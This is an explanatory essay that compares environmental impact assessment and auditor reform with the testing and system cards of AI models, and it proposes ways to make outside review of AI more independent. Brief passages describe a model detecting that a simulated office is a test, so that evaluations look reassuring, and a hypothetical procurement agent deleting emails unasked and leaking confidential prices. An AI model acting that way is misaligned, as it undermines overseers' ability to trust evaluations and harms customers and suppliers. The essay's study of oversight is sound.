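4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

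Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) at those plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. The table compares the two systems, counting a reading as "just below the limit" if it was between 75% and 100% of the limit.

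| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still recorded suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

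Pollution fell as well. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the fall came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

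The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for honesty. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The experiment also can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have done little, since an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

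The experiment tested audits of operating plants, not forecasts. A college can sample the same chimney ten days after the auditor, but nobody can count the frogs a road will kill before the county builds it. Re-measurement could check the parts of an impact statement that describe the present, such as the number of frogs and the August water level, and a second hydrologist could run the water model again. A bonus for an accurate forecast could be paid only years after the road opened. Duflo and colleagues see the same conflict in India's impact assessments, and quote a former environment minister's complaint that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report", but their results support reform there only by analogy.

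Later evidence also mostly concerns present conditions. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors more widely in 2015, which suggests it found the idea practical, though this was a policy change and not another controlled test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose the garage, and found that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on the people who write impact statements.

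### Outside testers of AI models

AI developers write their own system cards, choose most of their outside testers, and decide how long those testers have and how much of the model they can see. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with Astra.

Funding can also create a hidden conflict of interest. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a striking score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. The score may still have been fair, but outsiders had less reason to trust it.

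The techniques that make a road look harmless would work in a system card for the procurement agent.

| Technique | What the agent's developer could do |
|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Define the product as "ordering without human approval", which rules out a version that only drafts orders |
| Small study area | Test what happens in the customer's accounts but not what suppliers receive |
| Short period | End each test when the agent places the order, weeks before deleted emails become unrecoverable |
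| Vague wording | Write that the agent "may occasionally" delete emails, when trials suggest four times a year at each firm |
| Unmeasured effects | Report no leaks of confidential prices from tests that contained no confidential prices |

The largest developers have promised to hire external auditors. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says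 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

Having an auditor would be better than having none, particularly at a company that has never let outsiders inspect it. But if each company hires and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will have the same basic flaw as Gujarat's old system.

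Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and one criticism was that its evaluators would not need a licence.

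Licensing AI evaluators would keep out people who cannot do the work and give evaluators something to lose, but it would achieve little unless somebody also checked their work. Gujarat's auditors already had licences. Each team needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, the regulator recertified it every two years, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. Auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. A licensing rule could even do some harm if it shut out small research groups in a field that has few testers.

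### Trying the Gujarat reforms on AI

Random assignment would help even though qualified testers are few and specialised, because much of its benefit comes from taking the choice of tester away from the developer. Even the only tester in a field has little reason to flatter a company that cannot dismiss it. Gray Swan, for instance, looks for hidden instructions that hijack an agent, while Apollo Research looks for deception, so a draw would have to take place within each specialty, perhaps among only two or three teams.

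The shortage limits how much testing anyone can do. If three teams can each review six models a year and the six companies release 48, 30 will go without a full review. A regulator could give priority to models with new abilities and choose the rest at random, so that no developer knew in advance which of its lesser releases would avoid a full review. Testers also need time to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and longer assignments would probably suit AI too.

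Pooled pay is simpler, since the developers could easily afford to contribute to a common fund, though somebody else would have to run it. But testers also depend on developers for access before release, and many may hope to work for one someday. A fund would do little good if a developer could still give a friendly tester six weeks of access and a critical one three days. The rules would have to set a minimum testing period, guarantee access to the version that customers will use, and protect the tester's right to publish.

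Re-testing should in some ways work better for software than for smoke emissions, because a second team can run the same tasks on an identical copy. Suppose the first tester reports unintended outcomes in 3% of the procurement agent's tasks, and a second repeats 200 tasks and finds 12 such outcomes. If the true rate were 3%, 12 or more would occur by chance only about one time in 50, so the regulator would have good reason to ask about the discrepancy. Rare failures are harder to check. If the agent fails seriously once in 1,600 tasks, repeating 200 tasks would miss the failure about 88% of the time.

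A second tester who uses the same method will miss the same problems. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, so neither would have noticed any others. For AI agents, both teams could get the same reassuring result because the model detected that the simulated office was a test. Developers could also prepare for the test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions under laboratory conditions. Unannounced checks on the version that customers use would make such preparation harder.

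Secrecy is less of an obstacle to assessing side effects than to assessing some other risks. To learn whether an agent deletes emails, a tester needs a realistic mailbox and permission to run the agent thousands of times, but not the model's weights or training method. Finding out why it deletes them may require access to the model's reasoning and internal records. Financial auditors already see trade secrets on condition that they keep them confidential, and AI testers could accept similar terms if they remained free to publish how often the agent failed.

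The developer's greater knowledge is a harder problem. Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants, most with a legal limit, but no such list exists for what an agent might do to a company. The developer may know from months of internal use that its agent becomes careless when a mailbox is nearly full, while an outside tester with a few weeks might never try that. It makes sense for the developer to keep writing the card, since it knows where to look, but it should have to give the tester a list of every test it ran, including those it left out of the card. The tester could then repeat a random fifth of them. The list would not show tests the developer chose not to run, so the tester would also need time to investigate its own questions.

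Even an honest audit may change little if it has no consequences. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while plants slightly over the limit faced less of a threat and mostly continued as before. If an auditor found that the procurement agent was deleting invoices at thousands of firms, the developer would face no penalty under the White House accord for not fixing the fault. Customers could still punish the developer by switching to another agent, but only if they learned of the auditor's findings.

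## Outside review by the public, experts and courts

An environmental assessment also has readers whom the proponent neither chose nor pays. Residents, other government agencies, independent experts and judges can all criticise the county's study of its road, but most can at best demand a response, and very few can stop construction.

### Comments and replies

Under the 1978 US regulations, the public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft impact statement. The agency then had to respond to substantive comments by changing the document or explaining why it had not. A letter that only objected to the road needed little reply. But if a resident pointed out that the hydrologist had measured the water level in an unusually wet August, the Corps had to correct the forecast or defend it in writing, and a judge might later read that defence.

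Those regulations are gone, but comments matter more in court under the December 2026 law, which lets people sue only over issues they raised themselves. Bookbinder prefers the old rule, under which anyone's comment was enough, because the agency has had a chance to respond no matter who raised the issue. Cautious groups will probably now comment on everything they might want to sue over, which will give agencies more comments to answer.

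Other agencies comment too. The Clean Air Act has long required the EPA to review other agencies' impact statements and publish its opinion, and until 2018 the EPA also graded each draft. The EPA can refer a serious dispute to the CEQ, but neither body can order the lead agency to change its decision. The EPA has had much more power over wetlands because the Clean Water Act let it veto a Corps permit, though it had used that veto only 14 times by early 2023.

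### The Dutch commission

In 1987 the Dutch government set up the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA, or Commissie mer in Dutch), a standing body of experts. Dutch authorities can ask it whether the information in an assessment is good enough to base a decision on. The NCEA does not write assessments, which consultants usually do, and it takes no part in the decision.

For each project, the commission selects experts from a large database and visits the site, according to NCEA's *Its role in the Netherlands*. For a road through a wetland, it might choose a hydrologist, an ecologist and a traffic engineer. If the authority asks, the experts also read letters from the public, who may know things about the place that a visiting expert would miss. The commission publishes its advice, so residents can use it too.

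The commission can advise on what the report should study before anyone writes it. In 2025 this advice often dealt with the project's purpose and alternatives, according to the Commissie mer's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). A narrow purpose is much easier to widen at that point than after consultants have spent a year on the report. Once the report is finished, the commission can review it for missing information. This review is mandatory mainly for plans and programmes, and authorities can usually choose whether to request one for a single project.

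Authorities also have to pay for the commission's advice. The government introduced fees in mid-2014 and made the advice compulsory in fewer cases, and in 2015 the commission issued about 25% fewer reports than the year before, according to NCEA's *Annual report 2015*. In 2018 its reports for municipalities fell from 102 to 68. NCEA's *Fewer advisory reports* says the consultancy Berenschot found that high fees had put many municipalities off. Because the fee is set, the experts have little reason to flatter the authority that pays it. But the fee gives a small town that already expects criticism another reason not to ask for advice.

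The best evidence of the commission's effect is its own counts. In 2017 it found major shortcomings in 70% of the reports it reviewed, mainly missing information about protected nature sites and greener alternatives. Authorities sent back amended versions in half of those cases, and 80% of the amended versions were complete, according to NCEA's *Advisory reports in the Netherlands*. Out of every 100 reports, then, 30 were complete at the start, 28 became complete after the commission criticised them, and 42 stayed incomplete, as far as the commission knew.

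Nearly doubling the number of complete reports is a substantial effect for a body that cannot give orders. But the commission judged both versions itself, and a complete report does not guarantee a better project. Most reports are also still incomplete when first submitted. In 2025 the commission reviewed 68 reports and found that only six contained all the essential information. This does not necessarily mean that reports have become worse since 2017, because authorities that can choose whether to request a review may bring the commission mainly their difficult projects.

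The commission's advice is not binding. When the NCEA found that a report on Schiphol airport lacked information on nitrogen, carbon dioxide and noise, it advised the minister to add it before deciding, but the minister could have refused. Published advice is still awkward to ignore, because Dutch law requires authorities to prepare decisions carefully and give sound reasons for them. The Commissie mer's *Advies Gateway review* (2026) describes environmental assessment as a specific form of those two duties. If an authority disregards the advice without explanation, its opponents can use that against it in court.

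### What a judge can order

A court can't choose a better route for the road. When an assessment has broken the law, American judges have been able to send it back for correction, cancel the approval that relied on it, or order the builders to stop. In deciding whether to cancel, they weigh how serious the errors are against the disruption cancelling would cause, and sometimes they leave the approval in place. *Forbearing to Vacate*, a commentary from Ecology Law Quarterly, describes a case in which a court partly agreed with the challengers but let livestock keep grazing despite the possible harm to grizzly bears.

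A dispute over a dam near Denver involved all of these powers. In 2002 the city's water utility, Denver Water, predicted a shortage and proposed raising the Gross Dam by 131 feet. It applied to the Corps for a wetlands permit in 2003 and received one in 2017. Environmental groups sued in late 2018. A judge dismissed the case in 2021 because she thought it belonged in a different court, and the appeals court revived it in 2022, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Save the Colorado v. Semonite*.

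In October 2024 Judge Christine Arguello ruled for the groups. The Corps had started with 303 possible alternatives and looked closely at five, all of which involved altering the same dam. The EPA had advised the Corps that it was defining the project's purpose too narrowly, and the Corps had ignored the advice. Her *Order on Remedies* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) cancelled the permit, prohibited any enlargement of the reservoir and temporarily halted work on the dam, which was 60% complete.

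Arguello lifted the halt on construction in May 2025 because the groups had not shown that finishing the dam would do irreparable harm, according to ELR's *Save the Colorado v. Semonite* (2025). Denver Water finished the dam in 2026, at a cost of about $600 million, but was not allowed to fill the added space. On 15 September 2026, in *Save the Colorado v. Graham* (2026), the Tenth Circuit reversed her ruling against the Corps. It held that the Corps could combine several related purposes and had dealt reasonably with costs and climate change. Because the court found no violation, there was no longer a basis for the ban on filling the reservoir.

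The reversal was about whether the Corps had broken the law, not about the remedy for a violation. The case still helps show what remedies remain under the December 2026 law, because Arguello had found breaches of two statutes. For the NEPA breach, a judge could now only send the study back. The Clean Water Act generally lets the Corps permit only the least damaging practicable option. A judge who found a breach of that rule could probably still cancel the permit, as C2ES Action's lawyers also suggest.

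Some supporters of the bill said judges could still stop projects over NEPA violations under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, Sankar (2026) replies that people already bring every NEPA lawsuit under that act, so the new limit covers those lawsuits too. Sankar works for Earthjustice, which opposed the bill, but the argument looks right.

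### Lawsuits, length and delay

Agencies usually win in court. Waters (2026) reports in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* that about 387 NEPA cases reached the federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022, and that the courts upheld roughly 80% of the reviews. In 2024, agencies won about 81% of 26 decisions. Appeals are rare, at about 39 a year compared with more than 100,000 federal actions.

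Large energy projects are far more likely to be challenged in court. A 2025 study by Resources for the Future, cited by Joule Post, found that opponents sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had completed a full impact statement. The Breakthrough Institute's review of appeals from 2013 to 2022 found that they ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review was published.

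Environmental impact statements are long. The CEQ found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. The 150-page limit that Congress set in 2023 excludes appendices, so an agency can comply partly by moving material into them. The median time to complete a statement fell from 3.5 years for 2010 to 2018 to 2.2 years for 2024.

Critics blame much of the length of impact statements on fear of lawsuits. An official who leaves out a topic may lose in court, but nobody sues because a statement is too long, so officials include every doubtful topic. The Institute for Progress's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* adds that developers cannot predict whether someone will sue, how long the case will last or whether they will have to stop work in the meantime. That uncertainty raises borrowing costs and keeps some marginal projects from reaching the application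 stage. On this view, a high win rate in court is little comfort, because the agency may have won by delaying the project for years to write pages that nobody needed.

Defenders reply that the threat of a lawsuit keeps agencies honest in their studies and, like the duty to publish, pushes proponents towards less harmful designs. If Corps staff know that a judge may read the frog forecast, they have a reason to check it. On this view, agencies win most of their cases because they did the work properly.

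The win rate is compatible with both accounts. Neither side can easily count its best examples, because abandoned projects, whether wind farms or embankments, leave little trace. The Denver case doesn't settle the question either. Review and litigation took 23 years over a permit that the appeals court found lawful, far too long for a city that expected a water shortage by 2016. But a federal judge who read the same documents thought the Corps had dismissed alternatives without properly examining them.

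The evidence that review delays projects is stronger than the evidence that it improves them, though partly because delay is easier to measure. That doesn't mean courts should lose their powers altogether. Even IFP, which wants reform, shares Bookbinder's worry that agencies would then have less reason to comply. One of IFP's alternatives would make correction the default remedy.

### Who can challenge an AI assessment

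For AI, the public has much less to work with.

| | US impact statement | System card | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone | The AI Office; the public may see a summary |
| Who can comment before the decision | Anyone | Testers the developer invites | The AI Office and the evaluators involved |
| Must the author reply? | Yes, to substantive comments | No | Yes, to formal requests from the AI Office |
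| Who can challenge its quality | People who commented and allege direct harm, in court | Nobody has a specific right to | The AI Office |

Anyone can read OpenAI's card for Astra and complain about it, and OpenAI has corrected the card since publication. But no reader is entitled to a reply. Consumer protection law might apply to a card that contained false statements, but it would be much harder to use against one that left out an awkward test. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish reports, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

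In the EU, the AI Office can demand more information from a developer, test the model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the office to a serious risk. The panel is the closest EU body to the Dutch commission, but it has no duty to review each model report and publish its opinion. Companies that build products on another developer's model have a right to complain to the AI Office. The varnish maker whose price the agent leaked does not build on the model, so it would have to persuade a national authority that somebody had broken the act.

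Government institutes may know much more than they publish. The UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access or block a release. In 2024 it said it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government institute can download the model without asking permission. The UK institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025.

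Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that a regulator supervising a developer is not enough, because the regulator's standards tend to drift towards the developer's priorities. Under environmental law the public can sue the regulator, and this sets a minimum standard of care. People harmed by software have had more trouble suing, because American courts generally require proof of a personal injury, even if the fault lies in data about a whole population. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a faulty face-recognition match, could demand changes to police policy only because he had been arrested himself. The city changed the policy when it settled his case in 2024.

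The varnish maker may never even find out that the agent forwarded its quotation, and the developer might prefer not to find out either. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about, so it has a reason not to look. A right to sue over AI assessments could make this worse if every harm that a developer admitted became evidence in a claim for damages. NEPA mostly avoids this problem because people who sue under it seek a better study rather than compensation, so the Corps can predict the loss of a third of the frogs without owing anyone money for them.

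### Secrets and release dates

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of an assessment private. A full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals, and details of its training would help rivals. SB 53 lets companies remove such passages from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as the same concerns allow.

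In a more extreme case from environmental law, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that the Navy did not have to publish an impact statement about storing nuclear weapons in Hawaii, because the Navy could not reveal whether it planned to store any. The Navy might still have had to write a statement for its own use, but the Court accepted that no judge could check whether it had done so. For AI, it would be better to use reviewers bound by the same confidentiality terms as outside testers, though the public would have to trust them on the details.

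Speed looks like the harder obstacle. Three Anthropic system cards are dated between 1 September and 9 November 2026, about one every five weeks. At that rate, more than twenty releases would come out during a review that took 2.2 years.

But outside reviewers account for only a small part of those 2.2 years. The minimum comment period was 45 days. Reviews also take time because ecologists have to wait for frogs to breed, consultants have to write drafts, and agencies argue about the drafts. An agent's testers don't have to wait for a breeding season, and they can run thousands of simulated purchases overnight. The length of American reviews is therefore a good reason to set a deadline for outside review of AI, but a poor reason to forgo it.

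### Four weeks of expert review

A government could adapt the Dutch method to a fixed period of four weeks. For the procurement agent, the review might run like this:

1. On the first day, the developer gives a public panel its draft system card, access to the agent and a list of every test it ran.
2. The panel picks five experts, who spend two weeks looking for gaps. They might notice that the developer never tested the agent with a nearly full mailbox, or with quotations that suppliers had marked as confidential.
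3. The panel publishes its advice at the start of the third week and leaves out only what would help attackers or rivals.
4. The developer has until the end of the fourth week to publish a reply to each point. It can run the missing test or explain why it will not, and it may then release the agent.

If the panel missed its deadline, the release could go ahead, so reviewers could not block a product by being slow. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption. If five experts spent two weeks on each review, reviewing 48 models a year would take 2,400 person-days, roughly the work of eleven full-time people. The industry could easily pay them, but finding them would be harder. The Dutch experience with fees suggests charging every large developer a yearly levy and making the review compulsory, because a developer that pays per review and can decline one has a strong incentive to decline.

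The main weakness is that a developer could answer "we disagree" to every point. Dutch advice carries weight partly because an authority has to justify its decision afterwards, and nobody outside the company makes a similar decision about a model. The law would at least have to let a regulator reject a reply that does not address the criticism. A court could hear an appeal on that question fairly quickly, since it would have to compare a page of advice with a page of reply rather than decide how many of 303 alternatives deserved a closer look.

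The panel would also know nothing about the furniture maker's mailbox. The developer could publish the draft card at the start of the four weeks and take comments from customers and suppliers, some of whom know things that neither the developer nor the experts would think to ask about. One of the 5,000 firms might write that the only copies of its timber certificates are in the folder the agent tends to empty. Rivals would see the draft too, and a developer that keeps its products secret until launch would hate that, but the county also has to disclose its plans before it builds its road.

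## Whether predictions come true, and monitoring after approval

Reviewers can judge how well the county argues for its frog forecast, but nobody can know whether the forecast was right until the road has been open for several years and somebody counts the frogs again. Comparing a forecast with the actual outcome is called an audit. Only a handful of studies have done this, according to *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional institute in Australia and New Zealand.

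### How accurate the forecasts were

In a well-known American audit published in 1987, Paul Culhane compared 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements with what happened. Few were plainly wrong, and he found even fewer effects that the statements had missed. But only 30% of the outcomes were clearly close to the forecast. Almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. A forecast of "some disturbance to amphibians", for example, would be right whether the wetland lost 20 frogs or 600.

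Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could check only 488, and rated 383 of those (78%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. The 383 make up 44% of all the predictions. The 377 that could not be checked may have been less accurate, since assessors who are unsure of an effect have a reason to describe it loosely, which makes the prediction harder to check.

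Australian results were mixed. *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 Australian impact statements in 1991 and found their predictions less than 50% accurate. His percentage seems to measure how close the predictions came to the actual outcomes, so it is not comparable with the British figure, which is the share of predictions that were right. *Environmental auditing*, a 1992 study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, was more encouraging.

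Some newer audits also cover economic promises. Three coal mines in British Columbia produced only 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast tax revenue. These errors matter to the environment too, because a government may accept environmental damage in exchange for jobs and then get far fewer jobs than forecast.

These figures can't be averaged, because each auditor defined accuracy differently. Together they suggest that assessors usually identify the right kinds of effect but often misjudge their size. An audit that checks a document's forecasts one by one can also miss effects the document left out. Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel give an extreme example in Environment Canada's conference volume *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). The US government surveyed routes for a transcontinental railway in the 1850s, and the reports did not mention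 the near-extinction of the bison, which the railway would help to cause.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Some forecasts are worded too vaguely to check. Others are clear enough but go unchecked because nobody measured conditions before the project, nobody returned to measure them afterwards, or the builders changed the design and the forecast no longer described what they built. The lack of monitoring also keeps later forecasts from improving. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, wrote that it "has greatly hampered the development of predictive methods".

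A checkable forecast gives a quantity, a place and a date. "The road may affect amphibians" gives none of these. The county's ecologist could write that the wetland will have between 500 and 700 breeding frogs in the tenth spring after the road opens. The hydrologist could add that, in the first three Augusts, the water level just downstream of the embankment will be 8 to 16 centimetres lower than it would have been without the road. Anyone with a measuring pole and a similar wetland for comparison could test the water forecast years before the frog forecast can be checked.

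The range matters as much as the number. A forecast of between 0 and 900 frogs is quantitative and almost useless.

At the same conference, Peter Duinker gave a paper with the subtitle "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!" This is good advice for the profession, because a hydrologist can use a wrong number to find which part of the model needs repair. Individual consultants have less reason to follow it, because a wrong number gives their opponents proof of an error that a vaguer rival would never have to admit.

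### Monitoring and triggers

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA, 2019) divides follow-up into monitoring, evaluation, management and communication. For the road, this means measuring the water and counting the frogs, comparing the results with the forecast, adding culverts if necessary, and telling the public.

Detecting a decline in a variable population can take many years. Suppose the wetland averages 900 frogs, and the count typically varies by about 225 from year to year (one standard deviation). To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a loss of 300, the ecologist would need roughly nine years of counts before the road opens and nine after. The water level responds sooner and is easier to measure, so it is a better early warning.

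Adaptive management means approving a project on condition that its operator adjusts it as results come in. It works best if everyone agrees beforehand which results will trigger a change. The county's permit might require the county to add two culverts before the next spring if the water level falls more than 15 centimetres below the expected level two years in a row. Without a fixed trigger and response, the county could answer every bad result by promising another study.

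In 2007 a federal judge in California, ruling under the Endangered Species Act, rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small threatened fish, from the pumps that send river water to farms and cities. Under the plan, a decline in the fish would trigger a meeting of experts to recommend measures, but the agencies did not have to adopt any of them.

Somebody also has to pay for years of measurement. As part of their solution, Bond and colleagues propose charging all developers, including those whose projects don't need an assessment, to help fund adaptive management. They would accept shorter forecasts in exchange for more attention to outcomes. That would be reasonable for effects that build up slowly and can be reversed, but not for irreversible ones, such as a frog dying out before extra culverts are added.

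If the facts change before a project is finished, the agency may have to write a supplementary statement. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a case about a half-built dam, the US Supreme Court held that this duty lasts as long as the agency still has a major action to take. The Court let the Corps continue without a supplement because the Corps had reasonably concluded that new information about harm to fish was not significant. In a 2004 case about off-road vehicles in Utah, the Court found no duty to supplement the study for a land-use plan the agency had already approved. So if the frogs disappear five years after the road opens, NEPA probably does not require the Corps to reassess the project's effects. Any remedy would have to come from the permit's conditions.

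### Whether anyone carries out the mitigation

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the case about a ski resort, the US Supreme Court also ruled on promises of mitigation. The Forest Service had predicted that new homes and lodges would fill the valley with wood smoke, which in some weather would push air quality below state standards. It wrote that mitigation would "greatly reduce" the problem. But it was up to the county government to adopt the main measures, such as limits on fireplaces and wood stoves, and the Forest Service could not force it to.

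The Supreme Court unanimously rejected an appeals court's ruling that the Forest Service needed a complete mitigation plan and had to act on it. An impact statement must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to evaluate the effects fairly, but NEPA does not require anyone to adopt the measures. The Court reasoned that a federal agency would otherwise be unable to act until local governments had decided what to do. That reasoning is fair for measures outside the agency's control, but the rule also covers measures the agency could easily impose.

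An agency can make mitigation binding by writing it into the permit, but evidence from English housing estates suggests that developers may still not carry it out. In 2024 researchers visited 42 new estates with nearly 6,000 houses and checked for the wildlife features that planning conditions required. According to the University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife*, only 53% were there. Builders had left out 83% of the hedgehog gaps in fences and all of the insect boxes, and 39% of the promised trees were dead or missing.

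Compliance ranged from zero to 95% between estates but hardly varied with estate size or type of developer, which suggests weak enforcement more than a few bad firms. A campaign group, Wild Justice, published the research. The conditions came from ordinary planning permissions, not full impact statements, and larger projects may attract more scrutiny.

Even so, the figure casts doubt on impact statements that depend on promised mitigation. Singh and colleagues counted 425 effects that assessors no longer considered significant after mitigation. If builders delivered only 53% of the mitigation measures, about 200 of those effects would still be significant, even if every measure they delivered worked perfectly.

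### A data centre approved as a solar plant

A forecast can also fail because an agency applies it to a different project. In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved a small solar plant in the desert near Boulder City, Nevada, after an environmental assessment found no significant impact. The company, Townsite Solar 2, did not build the plant, and in November 2025 it asked to put a data centre on the site instead. The BLM agreed in June 2026. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reported that this was the first data centre approved on BLM land.

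BLM staff completed a checklist instead of writing a new assessment. They concluded that the two projects were "essentially" alike and that the old study was sufficient. The Center for Biological Diversity and Sierra Club's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026) lists the similarities the BLM relied on: the same parent company, site and roads, outside connections, and an industrial use. The table shows some of the differences. The water figures come from the challengers, who cite the 2023 assessment and the company's plans.

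| | Solar plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Produces up to 19 megawatts | Uses 167 megawatts |
| Battery storage | Up to 35 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |
| Water for construction | 25 acre-feet | More than 560 acre-feet |

On 1 September 2026 Judge David Gunter of the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a tribunal in the same department as the BLM, halted the project while the board considers appeals from the city and environmental groups. He called the two projects "fundamentally dissimilar in ways that affect the environment", according to the Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*. The BLM had described both construction periods as "12 to 18 months". The board objected that this wording masked a 50% increase, according to the law firm Beatty Wozniak's summary, *Federal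 Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026).

The order is temporary, and the project was still in dispute on 2 December, according to LEX 18's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026). Ethan Blevins, a lawyer at the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, told the Boulder City Review that the BLM could simply supplement the old assessment, take comments and go ahead. The public would then at least see a forecast of the environmental effects of the building the company plans to construct.

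The BLM could still reasonably reuse the 2023 survey of desert tortoises, because the site has not moved, but the prediction of how much water, power and noise the project will involve no longer applies. Disputes like this will probably become more common now that American law lets agencies reuse analysis from similar projects.

An AI model may stay the same while its tasks change. Suppose the developer tests the procurement agent when it can only draft orders, and six months later lets it pay invoices. The model, servers and customers are the same, much as the site and roads were in Nevada, but the old tests provide no evidence about how the agent handles payments. California's SB 53 requires a new report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it is unclear whether a new use of an unmodified model triggers that requirement.

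### A forecast for the procurement agent

A developer that writes only that its procurement agent "may occasionally" delete emails has made a claim that no result could contradict. Since trials suggest four rounds of deletion a year at a firm that gives the agent 2,000 tasks, it could publish this forecast instead:

*Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, among all customers who connect a mailbox, the agent will delete emails without being asked on between 1.5 and 2.5 of every 1,000 tasks. We are 80% confident of this range and will publish the result by 30 April.*

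A rate works better than a total because the number of customers may change. If all 5,000 firms use the agent at the expected pace, they will give it 2.5 million tasks in those three months, so chance will hardly affect the result. The agent's records show every deletion but not whether the customer wanted it. An outside tester could ask the firms about a random sample of 500 deletions.

An 80% forecast should fail one time in five, so one miss would not show that the developer is careless. Out of 20 such forecasts, about 16 should come true, and if only nine did, customers would know to distrust the next card. They would also know within months, whereas the county has to wait ten years to check the forecast about its frogs.

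Developers already have some of the numbers they would need to check their predictions. If OpenAI ran the monitor from its coding simulation on real tasks and published the rate of serious flags beside the simulated rate, readers could see how well the simulation predicts the real rate.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages and widen access only if the results are good, which is a form of adaptive management. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It published a small version in February and progressively larger ones until November, and looked for misuse in between.

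For the procurement agent, the developer might start with 50 firms for eight weeks. The firms would give it about 15,000 tasks, and at the forecast rate of 2 per 1,000 it would delete emails unasked about 30 times. The developer could promise beforehand to stop the expansion and remove the agent's permission to delete if it made more than 45 such deletions. If the forecast were right, the chance of that happening would be less than 1 in 100. Eight weeks is also long enough for the first deleted emails to pass the 30-day limit for recovery, so firms would have started to notice what they had lost.

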